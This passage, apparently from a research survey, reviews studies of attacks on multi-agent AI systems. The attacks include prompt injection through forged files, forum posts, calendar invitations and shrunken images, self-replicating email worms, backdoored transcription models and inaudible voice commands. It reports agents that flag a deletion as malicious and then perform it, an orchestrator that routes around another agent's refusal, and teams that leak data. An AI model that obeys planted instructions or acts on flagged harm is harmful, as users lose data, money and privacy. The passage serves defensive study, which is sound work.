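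*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a similar run step by step, with the newer model Kimi K2.6 as orchestrator. The user asked for a change to a system file that affects which machine a computer contacts when it looks up a web address. One agent helped prepare the change, then refused to apply it and identified the security risk. The orchestrator turned to a second agent, which called the change safe and made it. Two other agents were available, but the orchestrator consulted neither, and nobody undid the change. The experimenters had told one of the agents to disregard the risk, so the run is weak evidence of how often this would happen without such an instruction. It still clearly shows that a correct refusal can have no effect when the agent that refuses cannot stop the others.

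An agent may also recognise a danger and still not refuse. In an experiment from *TAMAS* (2025), a set of security tests for teams of agents, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them.

A team can also get a model to help with a harmful task without the model refusing at any point. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently refused when it worked alone but consistently failed to refuse when it operated the computer for a team. This was probably because the team had split each task into smaller ones, which hid the overall purpose. If so, the model lacked the information to judge the task, rather than overriding its own judgment. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) measured a related effect in GPT-5, which fully carried out 22.5% of hazardous tasks alone but 61.2% as the subordinate of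 a more permissive model.

### How far the Cornell figures reach

Harm that occurs in a team of agents is not always caused by their interaction. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, calls an effect "inherited" if it stays much the same when researchers remove the interaction between agents, and "amplified" if the interaction makes it more likely or more severe. It calls a compositional failure "composition-induced".

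The comparison with earlier injection attacks cannot show which of these the Cornell experiment found, because it changed the planted text but kept the same team of agents. Isolating the team's effect would require giving the same text to a single agent with all the same tools. That agent might well have run the code too, as a single copy of Claude with a calendar and a command tool did in LayerX's test. The runs in which an agent refused are better evidence that the team mattered, because the harm happened despite that agent's objection.

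The success rates also reflect the frameworks' default settings. They would not apply to a team if a company left out the code agent or required a person's approval before the agent ran anything. AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT are kits for developers, and a finished product may add filters and monitoring that they lack. But defaults matter in practice, as they did at ServiceNow.

Other researchers soon found the same weakness elsewhere. In July 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* with a set of demonstrations. The firm warned that a research assistant that retrieves a malicious web page could run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

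The same month, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models would install malicious software. All 18 did so when another agent asked, but most were already easy to fool. Seventeen complied when the request came directly in the user's prompt, and 15 when it was in a document they retrieved. The request from another agent therefore succeeded with one model that had resisted the direct request and three that had resisted the document.

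### The same weakness in newer models

Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, came closest to a retest on newer models. They used CrewAI, one of the Cornell frameworks, to build a seven-agent team for web tasks, and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. As in the Cornell experiment, the attacker controlled only outside content. Malla and Siby tried three attacks:

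- **Planted repair:** The user asks the team to buy something online, and the checkout fails. An agent looks for a solution and finds a forum post by the attacker, whose supposed repair sends the attacker the data that keeps the user logged in.
- **Delegation loop:** One website collects an agent's role in the team. Another uses it to make a second agent hand work back to the first while the first is still waiting for a reply, which crashes the run.
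- **Fake login:** An email leads the team to a page that imitates Amazon's login page, and the agent in charge of passwords fills it in.

The planted repair most resembles the Cornell attack, although its error is real and only the fix is false. The delegation loop targets coordination between agents, so it cannot work on a single agent, which has no other agent to hand the work back to. The table shows the share of team runs in which each attack fully succeeded.

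| Model | Planted repair | Delegation loop | Fake login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 83% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 50% | 69% |

The planted repair succeeded in 62% of team runs on average, within the Cornell range of 45% to 64%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the two attacks had different goals and Malla and Siby's users made theirs easier. When they asked the agents to buy the product, they also told them to look online for known fixes and apply them. Even so, the problem clearly persisted with newer models.

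The newer model in each family did not do better on every test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the delegation loop completely and warned the user about the suspicious request in 92% of runs. But it gave the first website its role in every run where it had no extra safety instructions, and its team fell for the fake login every time. Sonnet 4.6 complied with the planted repair in 6% of runs when it worked alone and in 58% when it worked in a team.

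By contrast, GPT-5.2 complied with the planted repair more often alone (75%) than in a team (47%). When GPT teams failed to complete the attack, Malla and Siby found, it was usually because an agent had wrongly concluded that the team lacked a tool it needed. This mistake protected the user by accident, but it would also stop the team from doing legitimate work.

Extra safety instructions helped some models much more than others. They cut the delegation loop's success rate from 100% to 8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 83% to 67% on GPT-5.2. CrewAI's reasoning mode, which makes agents plan before they act, did not reliably help. With it, the planted repair's success rate rose from 33% to 75% on GPT-5.2's team. Each of these rates comes from only 12 runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

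Malla and Siby, like the Cornell team, used a developer's framework, but Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both are coding agents that can delegate work to sub-agents, which often run on cheaper models. The agents had to use a store of files to answer questions about fictional events. Wang and Mannby had forged some of the files, but a careful reader could detect the forgeries because they were older than the records they supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

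Planted instructions failed in every set-up where Wang and Mannby tried them. That looks like real progress since mid-2025, when most of the models Lupinacci and colleagues tested obeyed a planted document, though the tasks were very different. False records still worked, and Wang and Mannby point out that these made no demands, so the models had no instruction to resist.

In Claude Code, the main model, Opus 5, accepted one set of forgeries in 1 of 180 trials when it read the files itself. When it had to rely on a sub-agent running the weaker Haiku 4.5, it gave the forged answer in 75 of 180. In Codex, a different forgery succeeded in none of 180 trials when the main model read the files and in 44 of 180 when a weaker sub-agent did. When the sub-agent was as strong as the main model, the forgeries succeeded in no trials in Claude Code and one in Codex. The Cornell experiment needed a comparison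 like this, in which the forged text stayed the same while the reader changed. The results suggest that the weaker reader was the main cause of these failures, since delegation by itself added almost none.

The harm in these trials was a wrong answer about an invented story, which is much milder than running an attacker's code. Wang and Mannby forced the delegation by removing Claude Code's file tools and instructing Codex to use a sub-agent. In ordinary use, the main model might check the files itself. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a single search could check a claim.

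A strong main model did not guarantee safety either. Codex's main model accepted one type of forged correction in 172 of 180 trials when it read the files itself. A more careful model helps only if the forgery contains something to notice. When Wang and Mannby removed both clues from the same type of forgery, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 trials alone and 173 with a sub-agent.

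## Email assistants: planted instructions that spread from one user to the next

In the experiments on teams of agents, the attacker's text reached one system and did its damage there. But an email assistant both reads and writes messages, so a planted instruction that makes the assistant copy it into the emails it writes can spread to the next person's assistant. Security researchers use the term "worm" for malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another.

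### How one message acts twice

Many email assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents for those that resemble the task and adds them to the model's context before the model writes. An email assistant searches the user's old mail, so it can mention a delivery date from last month without the user looking it up.

Suppose the owner of the furniture shop uses an assistant like this and receives a stranger's email containing planted instructions. The assistant stores it with the other mail. Two weeks later, the owner asks it to draft an email to a timber supplier. The search retrieves the stranger's email as relevant, so the model reads it just before writing. If the model follows the instructions, the draft contains private details from the shop's other emails, along with a copy of the instructions. When the owner sends it, the shop's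 data leaks to the supplier, and the supplier's assistant stores the instructions, which can spread from there in the same way.

Spread of this kind has four conditions, all of them ordinary features of a useful assistant:

- Storage: the assistant saves incoming mail automatically. If it saved only mail the owner had written or answered, an unanswered email from a stranger would never enter the store.
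- Retrieval: the search selects the planted email for a later task. Otherwise the model never sees it.
- Processing: the model obeys the instructions and copies them. If it leaks data but leaves out the copy, the harm stops with that message.
- Sending: the message goes to someone whose assistant works the same way. If the owner deletes the odd text from the draft, or the supplier has no such assistant, the chain ends there.

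The chance that a new email passes the infection on is the product of the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier ones happened, so the email cannot pass it on if any step is impossible.

### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) were the first to demonstrate planted instructions spreading from one email assistant user to the next. They named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. In the first version of the study, they used virtual machines on their own laptops and tested the worm with their own emails. They wrote the email assistant themselves because testing on an existing application might have released the worm.

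That version spread in two ways. The first was through the mailbox search. In the second, the assistant used the model's output to decide what to do with an incoming email, such as forwarding it, so the planted text could spread immediately without being stored first. The storage and retrieval conditions therefore apply only to the first route, but both routes require a model that follows the planted instructions and an assistant that sends email.

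In an updated version, Cohen and colleagues measured the mailbox route on a larger scale. They built a mailbox of 100 emails for each of 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose mail became public, and added the planted email to every mailbox. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then did three tasks 1,000 times each: replying to an email, expanding a draft, and writing a new email from a subject line.

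A trial counted as a full success only if the search found the planted email and the model copied its instructions word for word and disclosed at least one private item. When the model received 20 old emails as context, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts met this standard. The rate was lower when the model wrote from a subject line, which gave the search less text to match. Requiring an exact copy may undercount working attacks, since a slightly altered copy might still work.

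Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new user about once in every five emails. This estimate assumes that users send every draft and that every recipient has a vulnerable assistant. If only one recipient in ten had a vulnerable assistant, the rate would fall to once in every 50 emails.

The mailboxes were also very small. Choosing 20 of 100 emails at random would have included the planted one about 20% of the time, compared with 0.2% in a mailbox of 10,000. A real search is not random, but it did not clearly favour the planted email either. In a separate test that retrieved 60% of the mailbox, a search method from Google found the planted email 57% of the time and a smaller one found it 20% of the time, both below the 60% expected by chance. The one-in-five rate is therefore weak evidence of how fast the worm would spread through real mailboxes.

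In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, the version published at a computer security conference, Cohen (2025) reports faster spread, with each infected assistant compromising 20 new ones within one to three days. If one email in five succeeded, each infected assistant would have to send about 100 emails to do this, all to people with vulnerable assistants.

The harm in the Enron test was more limited than the theft in the furniture shop's order workflow, which sent its reply to the attacker. Morris II influenced what the model wrote but not who received the email, so the private data went to the user's own contacts. Cohen and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing people. Some of the data was also wrong. When the context held ten emails, 26% of the addresses the model listed appeared in none of them, and with 100 emails the share rose to 37%.

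### Catching the copy

A worm has to reproduce itself, which makes it easier to detect than a single planted instruction. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that compares each new email with the old ones the model has just read and raises an alarm if too much of the text matches. It caught every infected email in their main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of clean ones. It did less well on a different collection, Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as secretary of state. They did not test it against an attacker who was trying to evade it.

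Another defence they consider is to store mail only from known senders. This could stop the stranger's first email, but it would probably do little once the worm was spreading. The supplier's assistant would store the infected message because it now comes from the furniture shop, a regular customer, rather than from the stranger.

A person who reads each draft can also stop the spread. Attackers can hide the instructions, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the leaked data would remain visible. An assistant that sends replies automatically lacks this protection.

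### How many hops the instructions survive

A copy that works once may not work again, because each model along the way can alter it. Cohen and colleagues tested this by passing emails along chains of 20 employees, where each model's output became an email to the next person. They ran 50 chains and supplied the planted email at every step, so the test did not measure whether retrieval would have found it.

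The instructions were still being copied and leaking data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop. By the 20th, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model read. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed at around 100% for all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell to 64%. If the loss were the same at every hop, even Gemini's decline would mean a loss of only about 2.2% per hop, since 0.978²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

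*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how planted instructions spread between more powerful agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that run continuously, keep their own settings and exchange messages in shared chats. To succeed, the planted instructions had to survive a restart, run, and reach another agent. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models on an isolated network.

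The infection spread further when models did not have to rewrite the instructions. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that, in tests that stopped at five hops, the infection averaged more than four hops when agents passed on a web link or recommended an add-on, but about three when they passed on the instructions as text. A link leads to the same words however many agents share it, but a model that writes the instructions out again may paraphrase them or drop a detail, and the next model works from the damaged copy. Zhang, Wei and colleagues identify this loss of meaning as the main reason that chains died out.

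Morris II's text lasted longer in testing, but the email assistants only had to copy a passage and add some data, whereas each OpenClaw agent had to change its own settings and then persuade another agent to do the same.

Rewriting is not a dependable defence because an attacker can avoid it by using a link. Isolation worked much better. Matsuoka reports that a temporary sandbox, which kept the instructions out of an agent's permanent settings, cut complete infections to zero in the tests. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Blocking the harmful command could leave an agent that did no damage itself but still infected others, so a safety test that looked only for damage would have passed it.

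### From an invitation to the windows and the camera

Planted instructions can also spread between the functions of a single user's assistant. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed this in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, using their own accounts on Google's live Gemini assistants. The attacker sent a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document containing planted instructions. When the user later asked about upcoming meetings or recent mail, the assistant read those instructions while answering.

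In some tests, Gemini only deleted a meeting from the calendar. In others, it used functions unrelated to the question. It opened the windows in a flat, switched on a boiler, and started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. It also sent the titles of the user's meetings to an outside server by opening a web page.

Google had designed the system to prevent one agent from setting off another. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent kept its context private. But the calendar agent had to give the orchestrator its answer, which included the text of the invitation. The planted instructions therefore reached the one component that could start the agent controlling the house. The Cornell team used the same route through the orchestrator.

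The attack had limits. The attacker needed the user's email address, and the user's calendar settings determined whether a stranger's invitation appeared automatically. The user also had to ask the assistant a question that made it read the planted text. Launching other apps worked only on Android. Nassi and colleagues include a worm among their 14 scenarios, but they argue only that it could be built and report no test. Their experiments are good evidence that an attack can move between functions, but much weaker evidence that it can spread between users.

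The researchers rated 10 of the 14 scenarios as high risk or worse, using a scale they adapted from a car-security standard. They estimated that a full set of defences would bring every scenario down to medium risk or below. They based this estimate on how hard they judged the attacks would become, and did not rerun the attacks with the defences in place.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Unlike ServiceNow and Anthropic in the cases above, Google treated the attacks as a problem to fix. It asked for 90 days before publication and introduced more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google said it had tested these defences against the original attacks and many variations, and had rolled them out to all users before the findings became public. In its statement, it called the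 techniques "theoretical", although they had worked on its live products.

The confirmation requests most directly address how an attack moves from one function to another. Like ServiceNow's supervised mode, they give the user a chance to notice that a question about meetings has led to a request to open a window.

### How common is spread?

Brodt and colleagues looked for trends across 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They divided an attack into seven stages: getting instructions into the model's context, overcoming its safety training, exploring the system, persisting, receiving new orders from the attacker, moving to other agents or users, and causing the final harm.

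The review gives conflicting totals for attacks that crossed four or more stages. Its abstract says at least 21, and its introduction says at least fifteen. The table of cases by period settles the matter at 22:

| Period | Cases | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

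The count of fifteen covers only the last period. Morris II and the invitation attacks both reached five stages, and no attack crossed more.

The growth shows that researchers and attackers have learned to do more with a planted instruction. But the share of all attacks on businesses that are this elaborate may be lower than 22 in 36, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and longer attacks are more likely to become prominent.

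Only 11 of the 36 attacks moved to another agent, application or user, and most of those did not involve a message copying itself from person to person. The invitation attacks are among the 11 because they moved between apps on one device. Brodt and colleagues list self-replication as the means of movement in only two cases, Morris II and ZombieAgent, a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a commercial product, so self-replication is not confined to assistants that researchers built for the purpose.

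No one appears to have documented such a worm spreading uncontrolled between real users' email assistants. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, says Morris II establishes that such a worm is feasible, "not an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems". The real incidents in his review involved parts of the chain. For example, researchers who examined 98,380 public add-ons for agents confirmed that 157 were malicious, but found no outbreak that spread by itself. In another case, an AI model undergoing a security evaluation published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems downloaded it from a public registry and ran it, so it did not need to copy itself between them.

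People would probably notice a large outbreak, because they would find private details in emails from their contacts, but they might miss a small one inside a single company, especially if assistants were both writing and reading the messages.

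## Image and voice steps: content that one step sees and another does not

The email and calendar attacks used text, so a person or a filter could in principle have read the same words the model received. This is less certain with photos and phone calls, because software usually has to convert a photo or a recording before a model can use it, and the converted version may differ from what a person saw or heard.

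Suppose one customer sends the furniture shop a photo of a cracked table leg and another leaves a voicemail. Software shrinks the photo, then a model describes it and copies out any writing. A transcription model turns the voicemail into text. The complaints agent receives two paragraphs of plain text, which don't show that one sentence came from a label in the photo or that a second voice was speaking in the background of the voicemail.

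Each conversion is a trust boundary, and checks can easily end up on the wrong side of it. A filter that scans the customer's email before the conversion misses the words in the photo. An employee who looks at the original photo may miss content that the model detects. Brodt and colleagues conclude that any kind of content a model accepts can carry instructions, and that images and audio give attackers extra ways past both users and filters. The Cornell Tech experiment also included trials with images and audio.

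A label such as "transcript" helps only if the workflow itself adds it, because an attacker can type the same word. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which one planted instruction was disguised as the automatic transcript of a voice memo attached to an email. The general tactic of hiding instructions in legitimate-looking content worked in about 3,500 of 103,305 attempts (3.4%).

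### An image that changed when it shrank

Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once shrunk.

This is possible because shrinking an image discards information. If a picture 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk proportionally to 1,000 pixels wide, each new pixel replaces 16 old ones (4 × 4). Fine detail is lost, and coarser patterns can appear that were not visible before, as when a finely striped shirt seems to ripple on television. Trail of Bits compares this to copying the pattern on a moving ribbon by grabbing pieces at intervals. If the pattern changes too quickly between grabs, the copy may look nothing like the ribbon.

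According to SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, earlier image-scaling attacks mainly targeted older image-recognition systems, for example to make them misidentify a picture. Trail of Bits instead used the method to give a model instructions, which the model could then carry out with its tools.

The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, a Google program for using its Gemini models through typed commands. Trail of Bits connected it through MCP to Zapier, a no-code platform with access to a Google Calendar. The user uploaded an ordinary-looking image. The smaller version of the image contained the instructions, but Gemini CLI showed no preview of it. Gemini followed the instructions and used Zapier to send the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address, without asking the user to confirm. Zapier therefore supplied access to private data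 and a way to send it out, which are two of the three powers in the furniture shop's workflow.

The key permission allowed tool calls without confirmation. Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration for this connection, which approved every call automatically. According to Google's documentation for Gemini CLI, the setting that skips confirmation is off by default, so users who accepted Zapier's configuration lost the safeguard of confirming each call.

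AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of news coverage, reports that Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its default, secure configuration. Google reasoned that the attack could succeed only if users overrode safe settings.

Anthropic made much the same argument about Claude Desktop. Google is right that its default would have given the user a chance to stop the theft. But someone who accepts a connector's standard configuration may not realise that it overrides anything. The reply also leaves the underlying mismatch in place. Trail of Bits got hidden instructions through to the model in several other products:

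- Gemini's website, and its programming interface when used through a separate command-line tool
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's service for developers, which showed the user the full-size image while the model received the smaller one
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

Trail of Bits published no success rates for any of these products, and it described a theft step by step only for Gemini CLI.

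### How often the hidden text works

In later experiments reported in *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025), images succeeded 84.5% of the time when the system kept adjusting them in response to the target model, compared with 32.1% for images that stayed fixed.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues found a much narrower effect. They made 300 images, each 512 pixels square, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash to describe each image and report any text in it. They counted an image as a success only if the model missed the hidden instruction at full size and reported it after the image was shrunk.

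| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 pixels | 5.60% |

An image 64 pixels square is about the size of an icon, so few business workflows would shrink a customer's photo that far. Milder shrinking may still be unsafe, despite the lower rates. Zhao and colleagues used the same images at every size, whereas Trail of Bits first worked out how each product shrank its images and chose its attack to match. An attacker who knows the product should achieve higher rates than those in the table.

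An agent can also read a hidden instruction without obeying it. When Zhao and colleagues put their images on web pages, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. Harmful actions also occurred in 2.33% of comparison runs for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.67% for GPT-4o, so the images added only about two percentage points.

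That is reassuring about these two agents on those pages, but Trail of Bits needed only one success to take a user's calendar. Instructions in images also remain a broader problem. In July, *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reported that a harmless-looking image could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

### From speech to a tool call

Voice agents work in two main ways. In a cascaded system, one model transcribes the speech and a language model reads the transcript. In a speech-to-speech system, a single model takes in the audio directly. The cascade produces a written record that someone can check, but the transcript omits much of what a human listener would use to judge a request, such as the speaker's identity and tone.

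Accurate transcription does not protect a voice agent from spoken attacks. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) observes that these attacks work because transcription software faithfully writes down everything, including harmful commands. Builders tend to prepare for transcription errors instead. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents with business tools and rules for identifying callers, cascaded agents are instructed to treat garbled text as a probable transcription error and ask the caller to clarify. Speech-to-speech agents do not receive this guidance and are instructed to call the right tool as quickly as possible. Neither set of instructions would help an agent catch a clear sentence that the customer never said.

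In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) tampered with a transcription model so that it worked normally for most people but added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript when the speaker was one well-known actor. They then passed the transcript to an agent with banking tools in a simulated bank, as if it were the user's own message.

When Whisper-medium, a widely available transcription model, transcribed the recordings, the false request appeared in the transcripts of 93.2% of the actor's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. When the request appeared, the agent made the transfer in 47.9% of cases with Claude Haiku and 82.3% with Claude Opus. The rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet were in between. Multiplying the rates for the two stages suggests that about 45% to 77% of the actor's recordings would have led to a transfer, depending on the agent's model.

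The agents had little basis for rejecting the request, because it arrived in the place reserved for the user's instructions. The altered transcription model might also have passed a routine test. Its word error rate on audiobook recordings was 4.2%, compared with 3.46% for the original, although Krčo and colleagues used a smaller sample for the altered model. The fault was in the transcription model alone, but the false sentence led to a payment only because the model was connected to a banking tool.

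The attacker in this experiment must be able to alter the transcription model before the company uses it, which is much harder than sending an email. Krčo and colleagues also found that further training on clean recordings removed the hidden behaviour. A subtler version of the attack added or removed "not" to reverse a sentence's meaning. It worked in only 35% of suitable recordings and made the model noticeably worse at transcribing everyone else.

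An attacker who can't alter a model may still be able to get sound into its microphone. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that take in audio directly. They mixed a second voice into each recording of a user's request, disguised so that people would either not hear it or not understand it, and recorded which simulated tools the model called. The attack succeeded in 49.37% of trials on average and in 69.10% with Gemini 3 Pro preview, the highest rate of any model tested.

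The most resistant model, a small version of Gemini 2.5, followed the attacker in 26.95% of trials. But it completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro preview, so it may have resisted partly because it was bad at following spoken instructions. The attacks also reduced the average completion rate for the user's own task from 75.95% to 25.22%, which would often give the user reason to suspect a problem.

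Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a real phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers. Commands above the range of human hearing succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything, though these commands required specialised audio equipment. In a separate demonstration, the phone's assistant followed a command it heard to share the user's live location through a map app and text the link to the attacker, and the apps carried out the assistant's requests.

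Few published tests follow a customer's call through transcription, an identity check and a change to a real company's records. Krčo and colleagues used a simulated bank, and Liu and colleagues used mostly simulated tools, with a consumer phone for the rest.

### When the caller's voice is the password

Some companies identify callers by voice. The customer records a phrase, the system stores a "voiceprint" of its distinctive features, and later calls must match it. In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. He made the clone with a free online service and five minutes of recorded speech, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. Around the same time, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo developed an attack that beat such systems up to 99% of the time within six tries,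 according to the university's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*

Better technology has not clearly solved the problem. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, a paper from January 2026, found that voices cloned from very small samples easily passed commercial voice checks, and that detection software did poorly on cloning methods it had not been built to recognise. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) says the practical question for many banks is now how well they can tell real callers from generated ones on an ordinary phone line.

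A chained workflow can make a mistaken voice match more damaging. The identity check may match the voice with only moderate confidence but pass only "verified" to the next step. An agent that changes delivery addresses or resets passwords does not receive the call audio, so it has no basis for questioning the result. ServiceNow's impersonation flaw had the same effect.

People can make this mistake too. McWalters (2026), in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, imagines a help desk worker who hears what sounds like a senior executive urgently asking for access to a locked account. A worker may find the request odd and call the executive back, but an automated workflow will make that check only if someone has built it in.

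### Showing what the model received

Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of the images they accept rather than shrink them. If a product must change an image, it should show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools.

Refusing oversized images prevents the mismatch, even in a workflow that nobody is watching. A preview works only if someone looks at it. The user of Gemini CLI could have seen the hidden writing in a preview, but the furniture shop's workflow runs without an employee present. Neither measure protects against legible instructions in a photo that no person opens.

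A cascaded voice agent can show the caller its transcript as a preview. A caller who saw an extra sentence about a $5,000 transfer would probably object, but a missing "not" would be easier to overlook. If a phone caller has no screen, the agent would have to read the request back. A speech-to-speech agent may not produce a transcript.

Software can make some of these comparisons automatically. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. The detector cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. It still cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% for a new attack that they trained to evade it. General-purpose measures such as blurring or compressing the image left the rate at 67% to 69%, compared with 68% without them.

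The detector rejected none of the 70 clean images in the first test, but with a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%. It must also examine ten versions of every image, which would make screening slower and more expensive.

Liu and colleagues' defence for speech separates overlapping voices and blocks commands that seem to come from someone other than the main speaker. It cut the success rate of one inaudible attack from 81.55% to 33.95%. But it wrongly blocked 14% of legitimate requests made over cafeteria noise and 35% of those made over the noise of an office meeting, where other people were talking. A good clone of the user's voice could also defeat the defence, which depends on the two voices being different.

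### Confirming what the model is about to do

Trail of Bits considers user confirmation a stronger defence than any preview. It says text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit agreement. Requiring confirmation does not depend on finding the hidden instruction.

A useful confirmation request describes the action, including what the agent will send and to whom. "Allow Zapier to continue?" would not have revealed the theft. Confirmation requests must also be rare enough that people read them. Liu and colleagues suggest asking for spoken confirmation when their defence suspects a second voice, but they warn that this would be a real inconvenience. In a busy office, a third of legitimate user requests might trigger a confirmation, and users who tire of confirmations may switch them off.

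Confirmation by voice has another weakness: a caller with a cloned voice can approve their own false request, as ServiceNow's impostor did. The confirmation should therefore use a route that the caller does not control, such as the customer's banking app or a call back to the number on file. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that banks are already working on additional verification to counter cloned voices and video.

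## Laundering: how errors and doubtful claims gain credibility from model to model

Laundering happens when a claim or instruction passes through a model and loses any sign of its doubtful origin, so that the next step treats it as reliable. A voice check that turns a doubtful match into "verified" is one example. The false error reports in the Cornell Tech experiment relied on the same effect. Laundering can also happen without an attacker, because a model that rewrites an honest mistake can make it look better supported than it was.

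### One wrong figure in a financial report

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tracked errors through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from companies' official filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into a few hundred words of prose, and a reviewer checked the report. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer could tell whether the report was internally consistent but not whether it matched the filings.

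The chain worked through 140 questions. For each one, software changed two or three numbers in the researcher's text before the analyst saw it, making 346 errors in all. Singh and Pawar call these errors hallucinations, although the word usually means false statements that a model makes up. Because they had inserted the errors themselves, they knew exactly where each one began.

In one example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's text says $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The writer then reports that costs rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion and attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned.

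At first, anyone with the filing could find the error by comparing two numbers. The 8.3% is harder to check because someone has to work backwards through the calculation. The writer then adds an explanation for the false figure, which makes it more believable.

### Why the errors became harder to find

Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o to act as a financial auditor and, without access to the filings, flag suspicious claims in each agent's text. They also ran a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

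| Text examined | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest fall came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and the reviewer made little difference. In the final text, neither method found 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

Some of those 82 errors may have disappeared. The detection rates count all 346 errors, even though an agent can accidentally remove an error by leaving out the figure. In a later run with a different model and no checks, 39.3% of the errors had disappeared by the final report. Detection rates therefore probably fell both because some errors became harder to recognise and because others were gone, so the fall may overstate the amount of laundering.

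A better model would catch more errors, but it would still have to judge the claims without the filings. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's text to four other models, and the best, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, found 87.0% of the errors. The models were good at spotting false percentages, which were often implausible. False dollar amounts were harder to spot, because $71.2 billion is as believable a cost for Boeing as $63.1 billion.

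### Checking at every handoff

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar tested when to check the numbers. They ran the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, with one check after the reviewer, and with a check at each of the three handoffs between agents. Each check used a program to compare the numbers with the correct ones. At handoffs, the program also marked wrong numbers and instructed the next agent to use the corrected figures.

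| Measure | No checks | Final check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of the inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
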